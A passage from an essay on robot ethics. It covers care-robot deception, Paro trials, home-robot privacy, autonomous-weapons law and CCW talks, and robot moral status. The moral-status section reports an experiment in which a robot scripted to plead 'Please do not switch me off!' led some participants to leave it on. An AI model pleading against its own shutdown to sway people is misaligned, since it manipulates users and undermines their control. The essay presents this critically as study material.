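| External state: something in the outside world | A medical robot gives a patient a false picture of her health to sell her unnecessary treatment | Wrong whenever it would be wrong for a person |
| Superficial state: a feeling or ability the robot lacks | A companion robot acts as if it is fond of its owner | Usually not deception |
| Hidden state: an ability the robot has | A robot looks away while a concealed camera keeps recording | The most worrying kind, and often a betrayal |

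External deception includes the "therapeutic lies" already common in dementia care, such as telling a patient that a dead parent will come tomorrow. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes this practice and notes that better language models make it more feasible for robots. Under Danaher's rule, a robot may tell such a lie if a carer may. However, a good carer judges whether the particular patient would rather talk about her parent that evening.

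Danaher's view of superficial states contradicts the Sparrows' view. He points out that nobody can look inside another mind, so his partner can judge whether he loves her only by his behavior. He thinks people should judge robots by the same evidence. If a robot consistently does everything a fond companion would, its owner is justified in treating the fondness as genuine. To show that it can see, a robot has to act as if it sees, not just have painted-on eyes.

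One weakness of this argument is that a dog's behaviour is good evidence of its feelings partly because nobody built the dog to display them. If a company designs a robot to show signs of affection because customers like them, those signs are much weaker evidence of feeling. They might still do some good, and Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, observes that human carers sometimes simulate affection too. If the robot's affection were real, people might owe it something in return.

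Danaher explains what is wrong with hiding a camera in a robot by using the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. On this view, a robot that someone has lived with as a friend betrays them if it secretly records them for a company. Danaher admits the irony that this argument works only if the friendship was real. The Sparrows can condemn the recording more simply, as spying on someone who has been fooled into trusting the robot.

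### Paro against a soft toy

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial of Paro up to that time, which tested what the seal's robotic features added. The researchers recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. In nine homes, 138 residents each had Paro to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents had the same seal with its robotic features disabled. In the other nine homes, 137 residents received their usual care. The researchers filmed the residents and coded their behaviour.

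After ten weeks, residents given the working Paro looked at it more than residents given the disabled one did (by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium effect) and talked more (0.29, a small effect). They also showed slightly more pleasure than residents receiving usual care (0.20) and slightly less agitation on film (0.12), but the working Paro did not do significantly better than the disabled one on either measure. Staff questionnaires showed no difference in agitation between the three groups, though many staff did not complete them.

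Paro gave more pleasure than the soft toy in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the fifth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit. A few residents became angry, for example because Paro had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a care home with little money could use a soft toy, and that Paro should not replace time with staff.

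The result weakens the case for buying an expensive robotic seal, but it does not settle the dispute about deception. The soft toy may also have created an illusion of life, since people with dementia can mistake dolls for babies. Finding that the moving seal improved mood no more than the limp one therefore does not rule out illusion as the source of the benefit. The trial did not measure what residents believed. It also lacked the comparison the Sharkeys had asked for, a group who spent the 15 minutes with a person.

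Other studies are more favourable. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review of assistive devices, counts seven studies in which Paro significantly improved some aspect of well-being, such as mood or loneliness. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that in one ten-week programme, residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more from Paro. These residents are probably also the most able to understand that Paro is a robot.

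### What robots did to the work of care

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home studying how robots fit into its daily routine, which a trial of individual sessions cannot show. He describes the study in *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing. He first watched the staff work without robots. The home then tried the lifting machine Hug, the humanoid Pepper and Paro, but did not keep them. In a review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Hundt (2024) explains that the robots increased the staff's workload, because staff had to look after them too, and undermined the most meaningful parts of the job.

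Wright reported in MIT Technology Review in 2023 that care workers gave up on Hug within days, because wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with residents. Pepper was supposed to lead exercises, but residents joined in only if a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements. One resident became so attached to Paro that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, and another kept trying to pull off its fur, so staff had to supervise them.

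Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports more encouraging results from Japanese nursing homes. Both accounts may be right, since Wright studied three robots in one home, and robots that help on average can still fail in a particular home. The Stanford finding counts against the Sparrows' prediction that robots would inevitably replace staff. But Japan has too few care workers, so its homes have little reason to dismiss any. A home that can hire easily and is short of money might still replace staff with robots, as the Sparrows predicted.

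Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed a way to examine such cases in 2013, before her work with Robbins. Her method evaluates a robot within a single care practice in a particular place, such as lifting a patient on a hospital ward, rather than judging the robot good or bad in general. The evaluator identifies everyone who takes part in the practice, then asks how it realises four elements of good care, which van Wynsberghe adapted from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and responding to how the patient reacts. Finally, the evaluator asks how the robot would change each element.

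Van Wynsberghe compares two ways to lift a patient. An autonomous robot protects the nurse's back from strain, but the nurse no longer touches the patient and loses the chance to notice that the patient is in pain. A powered suit worn by the nurse also takes the weight, but keeps the two face to face. The suit is the better choice under van Wynsberghe's method, which would probably have revealed the trouble with Pepper before the home paid for it. The method is less helpful when the elements of care conflict with what the patient wants. For example, the man who needed the urine bottle might have been glad to do without a nurse's attention.

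### Who can see inside the home

Home robots usually need cameras to navigate, and people the owner did not expect may see the pictures. In 2022, MIT Technology Review obtained 15 images that development versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken inside people's homes. One of the machines had filmed a person using the bathroom. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to another company, Scale AI, whose workers labeled the objects in them to train the software. Some of those workers, in Venezuela, shared the images in private online groups. iRobot replied that the robots were test models it had never sold and that the testers had agreed to the recording. Some testers later said they had not understood that people would look at the images.

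Asking whether people consented is therefore not enough. In *Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI*, a review of research on human–robot interaction, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2020) also ask whether people know what data a robot will collect and who can access it. A tester may agree to train a vacuum cleaner without realizing that a stranger might see her bathroom.

Some humanoid home robots let a stranger see inside the home live. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. If NEO cannot do a chore by itself, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can take control and see the room through its cameras. 1X said that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could have people blurred in the picture and put parts of the home off limits.

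These safeguards protect the account holder but do much less for a cleaner, a visiting grandchild, or a father with dementia whose daughter bought the robot and approves the sessions from her office. If he thinks he is alone with a machine, the robot is concealing something about itself in the way that worries Danaher, even though the company has told the daughter everything. Danaher suggests always asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and compares the problem to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a woman falls in love with one man through letters that another man wrote.

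The Sparrows thought that some people might prefer an occasional visit from a remotely controlled robot to permanent cameras in the living room. They also feared that relatives would stop visiting in person once they could check on someone from a distance.

### Rules for companions and toys

By 2026 the market for robots that offer affection included much more than robotic seals. In June the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a series of lifelike humanoids starting at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the series soon had more than 13,000 advance orders, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids UBTech had sold in 2025. UBTech says the robot can recognise more than 20 emotions and calls it an "emotional companionship" device, not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner.

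In July two Chinese industry bodies issued a voluntary initiative to guide companies developing such robots. China's internet regulator had gone further in December 2025 with draft rules for AI services that imitate people. The draft required services to remind users that they are dealing with a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and help those who become dependent. It also banned services from impersonating an elderly user's relatives. That would rule out a robot that comforts a widow in her husband's voice, which some carers might regard as a therapeutic lie.

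A California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think it was a person, and to remind children of this every three hours. The same month, state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with built-in chatbots to minors. Many of these toys cannot move and so are not robots, but a child may still confide in them. The European Union's new toy regulation, which came into force that January but mostly applies only from 2030, requires manufacturers to consider the risks of digital toys to children's mental health.

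Reminders address the false belief central to the Sparrows' argument. They seem less likely to prevent attachment, since children still saw robots as friends after a tour of the machinery. Limits on use and the ban on impersonating relatives address the effects more directly, which is closer to the Sharkeys' approach.

### What further trials could settle

Several of these disputes are partly about facts. Researchers could compare Paro with a human visitor who stays for the same 15 minutes, and ask residents what they think the seal is. They could also record whether families visit less often after a robot arrives and whether managers cut staff hours. Robots that converse through language models need longer trials than Paro had, because a constant supply of new conversation may hold people's interest long after the first month, and dependence may take as long to appear.

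Such a trial would not show whether comfort based on a mistaken belief is good for someone. Suppose residents with a talking robot were happier than those with a human visitor, and most of them believed the robot loved them. The Sharkeys would look for harmful side effects, Danaher would ask whether the robot was hiding anything, and the Sparrows would regard the happiness as part of the problem. A trial also could not show how much privacy a fall detector is worth, or whether a nurse's touch matters to a patient who would rather not have it.

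Sparrow and Sparrow proposed asking old people through a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample questions roboticists and their critics at length before voting. They insisted that the choice should not be limited to a robot or nobody, since a society could also pay for more carers. They expected the voters to reject most of the proposed uses. Such a poll would be better than guessing, but many people given robot companions have advanced dementia and could not take part. Those who could would be voting on what they will want at ninety, when they may no longer care whether a robot seal is a real animal.

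## Whether a robot may decide to kill, from 2007

In a newspaper article in August 2007, Noel Sharkey called for international rules on machines that decide for themselves whom to kill. The same year, Ronald Arkin published the first plan for his ethical governor, software that checks an armed robot's proposed attacks, and argued that such robots could behave better in war than soldiers do. Their dispute is separate from Sparrow's worry that nobody could be responsible for what an autonomous bomber does, because letting a machine choose the victim might be wrong even if a general were always responsible for the killing.

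### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most common definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. Under the directive, which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* quotes, a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The weapon doesn't have to be intelligent, and a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched it on seems to fit the definition.

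Other governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions. Britain's required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which they thought no existing system could do. France stated that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. China listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills regardless of the target. A weapon like that would already be illegal, so a government using this definition could support a ban without giving anything up. The definitions differ partly because governments choose them with such consequences in mind.

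In September 2026, government experts agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for restricting weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, such a system combines weapons and technological components that operate together. It can, without an operator's intervention, identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death.

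According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that this definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. He also explained that officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves. If they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon works out which objects to attack, the weapon falls within the definition.

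What counts as part of a "system" is still unclear. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari points out that the final wording might include any sensor in a network that could contribute to an attack. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that an earlier draft did not cover AI programs that only recommend targets to a person, although Israel has reportedly used such programs in Gaza. When an officer approves a recommendation after a few seconds, the decision is formally the officer's, but the program's output may have largely determined it.

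### Could robots commit fewer war crimes?

Arkin starts from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property when there was no need.

A robot need not protect its own life, so it can wait until someone shoots at it before it fires. It does not want revenge when a comrade dies. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report what they do, which might discourage crimes even if the robot never fired.

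Arkin compared robots with real soldiers, so the robots did not have to be perfect. His argument depended on how well they performed, and he supported a moratorium on using them until they could meet the standards of international law.

One objection is that soldiers commit many atrocities on orders. A robot without fear or hatred also lacks pity, and will carry out a massacre that some soldiers would refuse to join. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warned that dictators could turn such weapons on their own people. Arkin's governor is supposed to stop a robot from obeying unlawful orders, but a commander who wants a massacre can have it removed, much as Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one by changing a line of code. Arkin's argument is therefore most persuasive for armies that already try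 to obey the law, whose crimes come mainly from soldiers losing control.

Even for those armies, the argument is a prediction. Testing it would take records of how often robots and soldiers wrongly kill people in similar situations. The number of people endangered at once would matter as well as the average rate, because a software fault could affect every robot of the same model on the same day, while an angry soldier endangers only the people near him.

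Governments now make the argument too. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate says autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm in war. He opposes any new restrictions and wants each state to decide how to keep the weapons under control. Arkin's argument does not support that conclusion, because it depends on the robots being proven first.

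### Fighters, civilians and proportion

The laws of war require attackers to aim only at military targets, a rule called distinction. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. Sharkey argued that robots could not apply either rule.

His argument about distinction began with the cameras and heat detectors of the time, which might show that something was a person but not whether the person was a fighter. Programmers also had no usable definition of a civilian to give the machine. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as, roughly, everyone outside the armed forces, and they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer carrying a rifle may be guarding his goats. To judge this, a soldier considers what the man is doing, who is with him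 and what has happened in the area that week.

Better technology could overturn much of this. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2007, and a machine could in principle use the same context as a soldier. An army could measure how often each mistakes a civilian for a fighter, but good data would be hard to get because nobody reliably records who the dead were and enemies will try to fool the machine.

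Some objections to autonomous weapons are explicitly of this temporary kind. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such models were not yet reliable enough, but accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence. His objection leaves open whether it would be wrong to let a reliable machine decide to kill.

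The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further and wants a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. They might kill civilians, or fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. A good enough machine could in principle prove this forecast wrong. But the ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and terrorists would get hold of these weapons, which more accurate recognition would not prevent.

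Sharkey splits proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aiming point that will do the least damage, which software can help with. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If bombing a command post would probably kill six civilians, whether that is too many depends on how much the post matters, and there is no common unit for lives and military advantage. A better computer could estimate the deaths more accurately, but it could not work out how many deaths the post is worth.

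Human commanders have no common unit for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage either, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that people could set a cautious limit on civilian deaths beforehand, as Arkin's governor requires, which would leave the value judgment to humans.

This reply works as long as the situation stays roughly as the commander expected. If the enemy general leaves the post an hour after launch, bombing it may no longer justify six deaths. The ICRC gives a similar example for distinction. An army may use a civilian bus to move troops, but the bus may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon strikes. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Shorter missions and better sensors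 would also help.

Technology cannot settle how many deaths a military advantage is worth, or whether a person must make that judgment for each attack. Taddeo and Blanchard similarly write that more refined weapons might one day meet the legal tests but would still face the objection that machine killing violates human dignity, no matter how sophisticated the machine is.

### Killing for the right reasons

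Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that there would be something wrong with a robot's killing even if the robot never mistook a civilian for a fighter and never caused excessive harm. They agree with McDowell that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, but their second argument does not depend on that claim. In it, they grant that the robot's choices might be as good as a person's, or better.

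Purves and colleagues ask readers to imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to murder its members. His country goes to war with them for a just cause, so he enlists and kills only lawful targets. Nobody can fault his choice of targets, but most people would be troubled by sending him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. Purves and colleagues argue that a robot cannot kill for the right reasons either. If it has no beliefs or desires, it acts for no reasons, and if it has reasons of some kind, they are not moral ones. They conclude that even a robot's accurate decisions are deficient in at least one respect.

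The racist soldier is not quite a fair comparison for the robot. People are presumably troubled by the soldier's hatred, and the robot does not hate anyone. It may be more like a falling rock, which has neither a good motive nor a bad one. Purves and colleagues need the absence of a good motive to be a defect in itself, and the soldier example does not establish that.

Michael Robillard replied in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that their argument is inconsistent because it treats the weapon as making real decisions but unable to be responsible for them. If the weapon is not a genuine agent, the people who designed and deployed it made the real decisions, and they may have had excellent reasons. Israel's government had taken a similar position, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, that humans always decide and weapons are only "decided upon".

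This is convincing for a weapon that someone launches at a warship they have already identified, but less so for one that patrols a city for a week looking for anyone who matches a description. The commander had a reason to send it, but nobody has considered any reason for killing the particular man it finds. Robillard could answer that the same is true of much ordinary warfare, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage also knows nothing about the individuals under it.

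Purves and colleagues think the missing reasons could be outweighed if robots killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do. Their objection is therefore compatible with using the weapons if Arkin's prediction comes true by a wide enough margin.

### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow bases his objection to robots that decide to kill on the relation between the killer and the person killed. He draws on a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even a hostile act must be aimed at its target as a person. Nagel thought soldiers could meet this standard when they fought someone because of the threat he posed. Sparrow argues that a robot breaks the relation because no human being considers the enemy at the moment when his life is at stake.

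Jenkins and Purves replied in the same journal later that year. They argue that, by Sparrow's reasoning, it would also be wrong to use weapons that nearly everyone accepts. The crew that launches a cruise missile may be hundreds of miles away and never learn who was in the building it hits. If a commander can respect the enemy while using a missile, they see no reason why the commander could not do so while using a robot. They add that if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, sending robots might show more respect for the people in danger.

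Sparrow anticipated the comparison with long-range weapons. Part of his answer is that what counts as respect depends on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier's body does him no physical harm, but people understand it as an insult, and many feel the same revulsion at the idea of being killed by a machine. But conventions change, and if armies used autonomous weapons for thirty years, people might come to see them much as they now see missiles. This part of the objection would then have lost its basis. A critic of the weapons could also accept the comparison and conclude that some long-range bombing is disrespectful too.

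The objection from respect applies only to killing people. It gives no reason to stop a robot from destroying an empty radar station, and little reason to worry about a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. In practice it would support roughly the ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people. It also counts against some hurried human decisions, because an operator who approves fifty names an hour from a computer's list may not think about any of them as people.

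### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described what may have been the first use of an autonomous weapon against people. During fighting in 2020, forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued retreating troops with drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

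The panel did not say whether any Kargu-2 had attacked in autonomous mode or whether one had killed anybody, though many news reports concluded that a robot had hunted people down by itself. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, so finding the wreckage would not show who or what had chosen the target. The CCW definition of 2026 partly avoids this difficulty because it covers what a weapon can do. If the panel described the drone correctly, it could count as an autonomous weapon even if a person had aimed it every time. An investigator would still need its logs to learn whether a machine had decided to kill.

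### Talks from 2014 to 2026

States began informal talks under the CCW in 2014. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Supporters of new rules also turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority but cannot bind states on such matters. It passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023, and a year later it voted 166 to 3 to call for further consultations.

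The CCW experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It includes the definition and a requirement for human judgment and control, but governments interpret that requirement differently. Türkiye recorded its view that a person need not directly control a weapon at every phase of its use. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text good enough to start negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). More than 70 states had already taken that view of the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

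In October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva the following month. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

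States therefore agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could also be seen less favourably. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

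Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. One precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated separately after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. Most of the world's states joined it, but the United States and Russia did not.

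## Whether a robot can be owed anything, from 2010

The 2006 roadmap put off the question of whether people owe robots anything, but within a few years philosophers and computer scientists took it up. They asked whether a robot could be a moral patient, so that people could wrong the robot itself. Legal status, such as that of the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament debated, is a separate question. Legislators can grant such status for practical reasons, and *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* points out that ships have had it.

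### Servants that nobody has to rescue

In the mid-1990s Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who later helped write the British principles, worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Colleagues still told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that this reaction was a mistake and that people should regard robots as servants they own.

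She did not use "slave" to mean a person whom others own. She says in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that she regrets her paper's title because readers thought she meant that robots could be human and that people should treat them badly.

Bryson's argument starts from the fact that people decide a robot's goals. A robot cannot be frustrated unless someone gives it goals it cannot reach, and frustration will not distress it unless someone programs it to be distressed. A robot could detect that a person is damaging it, report this to its owner and keep away from the person without suffering. Bryson also sees harms in treating robots as persons. People have limited time for one another and may spend it on machines, and institutions may blame a machine for what their own staff should have prevented.

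She concludes that builders have a duty to make robots whose owners owe them nothing. She says builders should back up a robot's memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates between saving a human and saving a robot from a burning building. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, similarly argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture anything with the critical traits of a moral subject.

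Bryson therefore does not need to show that a robot could never be a moral patient. But her advice assumes that builders can tell which designs would create one. If nobody knows what makes a machine able to suffer, even a careful company might accidentally build one that can, and a careless company might do so deliberately because lifelike robots sell.

### Cruelty to robots and its effects on people

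Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2012 that the law might protect social robots much as it protects animals from cruelty. She followed Immanuel Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people, and did not claim that the robots had feelings. If people get used to ignoring a lifelike robot's cries when someone kicks it, they may come to ignore the cries of a dog or a child as well. Philosophers call this kind of duty indirect, because it concerns the robot but people owe it to one another.

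Darling's argument depends on the prediction that people who mistreat robots will go on to treat others worse. Experiments have shown that people feel for robots but may mistreat them anyway. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a student stronger and stronger electric shocks, with a robot as the student. Many participants were visibly uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human. In another study, all the participants obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did it. Neither result shows whether the participants treated anyone worse afterwards.

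If such an effect exists, it would justify protecting only robots that look or sound alive. A manufacturer could then avoid the problem by following Bryson's advice and making robots less like people and animals. And if hitting robots made people gentler with one another, Darling's argument would support allowing it.

### A robot that asked to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether people would spare a robot that protested. Each participant spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted and joked with half of them and kept to the task with the rest. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. About half the participants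 heard the robot cry out "Please do not switch me off!" and add that it was scared.

| | Left the robot on | Tried to switch it off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot protested | 13 | 30 | 43 |
| Robot stayed silent | 1 | 41 | 42 |

Those who did switch off a protesting robot waited about 10 seconds on average, compared with under 5 when it did not protest. They hesitated longest, about 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike beforehand. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to be harder to switch off. They suggest that people struggled to make sense of an emotional outburst from a machine that had shown no emotion before.

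Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they left it on because they had been given a choice, and two said they were afraid of doing something wrong. Nearly all the participants were students, and they knew that cameras were recording them.

The counts from the experiment show that one frightened sentence from a robot can change what some people do to it, even if most of them switch it off anyway. A company that wanted customers to keep a product running could exploit this. The experiment did not test whether the robot minded being switched off. Its lines were scripted, and a person in another room chose when it delivered them.

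### Standing that comes from relationships

Mark Coeckelbergh and the American philosopher David Gunkel reject the usual approach, which is to pick a property, such as the ability to suffer, and check whether robots have it. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, lists their four objections. The method starts from what humans are like and works outwards. It relies on properties that nobody can observe directly. It presents a moral decision as a neutral, scientific one. It also inherits criteria from earlier generations, who used theirs to exclude women and slaves.

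Their alternative draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that people meet others and have to respond to them before classifying them. On this view, a being gains moral standing through the part it plays in people's lives. Writing about animals, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel single out naming an animal and letting it live in the house. A family that eats pork may be horrified at the idea of eating its own pig. Gunkel later extended the approach to robots, and a household robot with a name would seem to have a similar claim to moral standing.

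This is a good description of how people come to care about things. As a guide to what they should care about, it implies that a stray dog nobody has named counts for less than a pet, even though it feels a kick just as much. Danaher makes the same objection about robots, asking why a robot that behaved just like a human should count for less because it had no name. The switching-off experiment raises the opposite problem, because if people's responses gave the robot its standing, a scripted sentence would have created that standing in some sessions and not in others. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could answer that ten minutes is too short to form a relationship, and they acknowledge that their approach is not meant to tell people exactly how to treat a machine.

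Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also deny that personhood is an inner fact to discover. They treat it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons and can split up. A court can "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, without anyone believing that the ship is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognize its importance to the local Māori people, who regard it as an ancestor. These examples show that a community can create duties regarding a thing, but not that the thing itself would be wronged if the community refused to create them.

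### Danaher's argument from behaviour

Danaher proposed a test in 2020 that does give definite answers. He calls it ethical behaviourism, and the argument for it has two premises:

1. If a robot behaves roughly like another being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. Therefore, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

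Something has significant moral status if others may not harm it without a strong moral justification. If a robot had this status, it might be wrong to damage it, erase its memories or switch it off without good reason.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Danaher accepts that the ability to feel may be what ultimately matters, but argues, as in his defence of robot affection, that behaviour is the only evidence of it. He counts brain activity as behaviour too, since scientists learned which patterns go with pleasure by asking people in scanners how they felt. He asks readers to imagine discovering that their spouse of twenty years is an alien made of silicon. If the alien were as loving as ever, he argues, it would be cruel to decide that it no longer had moral status. He concludes that the right behaviour is enough for moral status, but does not say it is necessary.

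The second premise depends on which being the robot has to resemble. Robots may not meet the standard of a competent adult human for a long time, but Danaher thinks some may already be close to that of a chicken or a mouse. He leans towards the lower standard because he considers it worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that does not. But including too many can also do harm, since someone might die trying to rescue a robot that felt nothing.

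Danaher also suggests that if companies make robots with moral status, they should make the ones that will have the best possible lives, a conclusion Bryson would want to avoid.

### Is imitation evidence of feeling?

Signs of pain that a company designs into a robot raise the same doubt as designed signs of affection. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argued in 2017 that as long as a robot's programming can explain its behaviour, people have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything.

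Danaher replies that origins do not settle moral status. Parents may one day choose their children's genes, and the children would matter no less. He adds that we can only show a performance is fake by observing more behaviour. Suppose a friend limps into the office complaining of a sore leg. If she sprints down the street the next day, she was probably pretending, but if she limps everywhere and complains to everyone, there is no reason to doubt her. Danaher would examine a robot the same way, so a single plea not to be switched off would prove very little.

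Smids (2020) argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that this misses the point of the objection. A critic can agree that a manufactured being might have moral status and still hold that its design affects what its behaviour is evidence of. Smids imagines a robot dog that screams and shrinks away when someone hits it, just as a real dog does. Either the robot feels pain, or its designers made it simulate a dog in pain. The second explanation is much more plausible, because nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain and the designers had no need to build one. A real dog has nerves and a brain that resemble a human's, because dogs and humans share ancestors.

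Smids also shows that resemblance cannot be the whole test. A company could build a robot that searches for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. No animal behaves like this, so there is nothing to compare the robot with, yet it would have as good a claim as the robot dog if both ran on the same kind of processor. Smids argues that people actually look for the best explanation of the behaviour, so they have no reason to ignore what they know about how the robot was made.

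This seems right for any robot whose cries come from a recording or a script, but it is less decisive for a robot that learns. Suppose a walking robot with a damaged leg began to limp and to avoid the stairs where it fell, though nobody had programmed it to do either. Its designers could not say they had added the behaviour for show. They could say the robot had learned to protect its leg because it scored better that way, but a biologist might say something similar about the dog.

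According to *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, Danaher has since revised his theory to admit a wider range of evidence. The revision makes the theory easier to defend but less useful as a simple test, since people would again have to argue about which facts matter and why.

### Robot rights and human welfare

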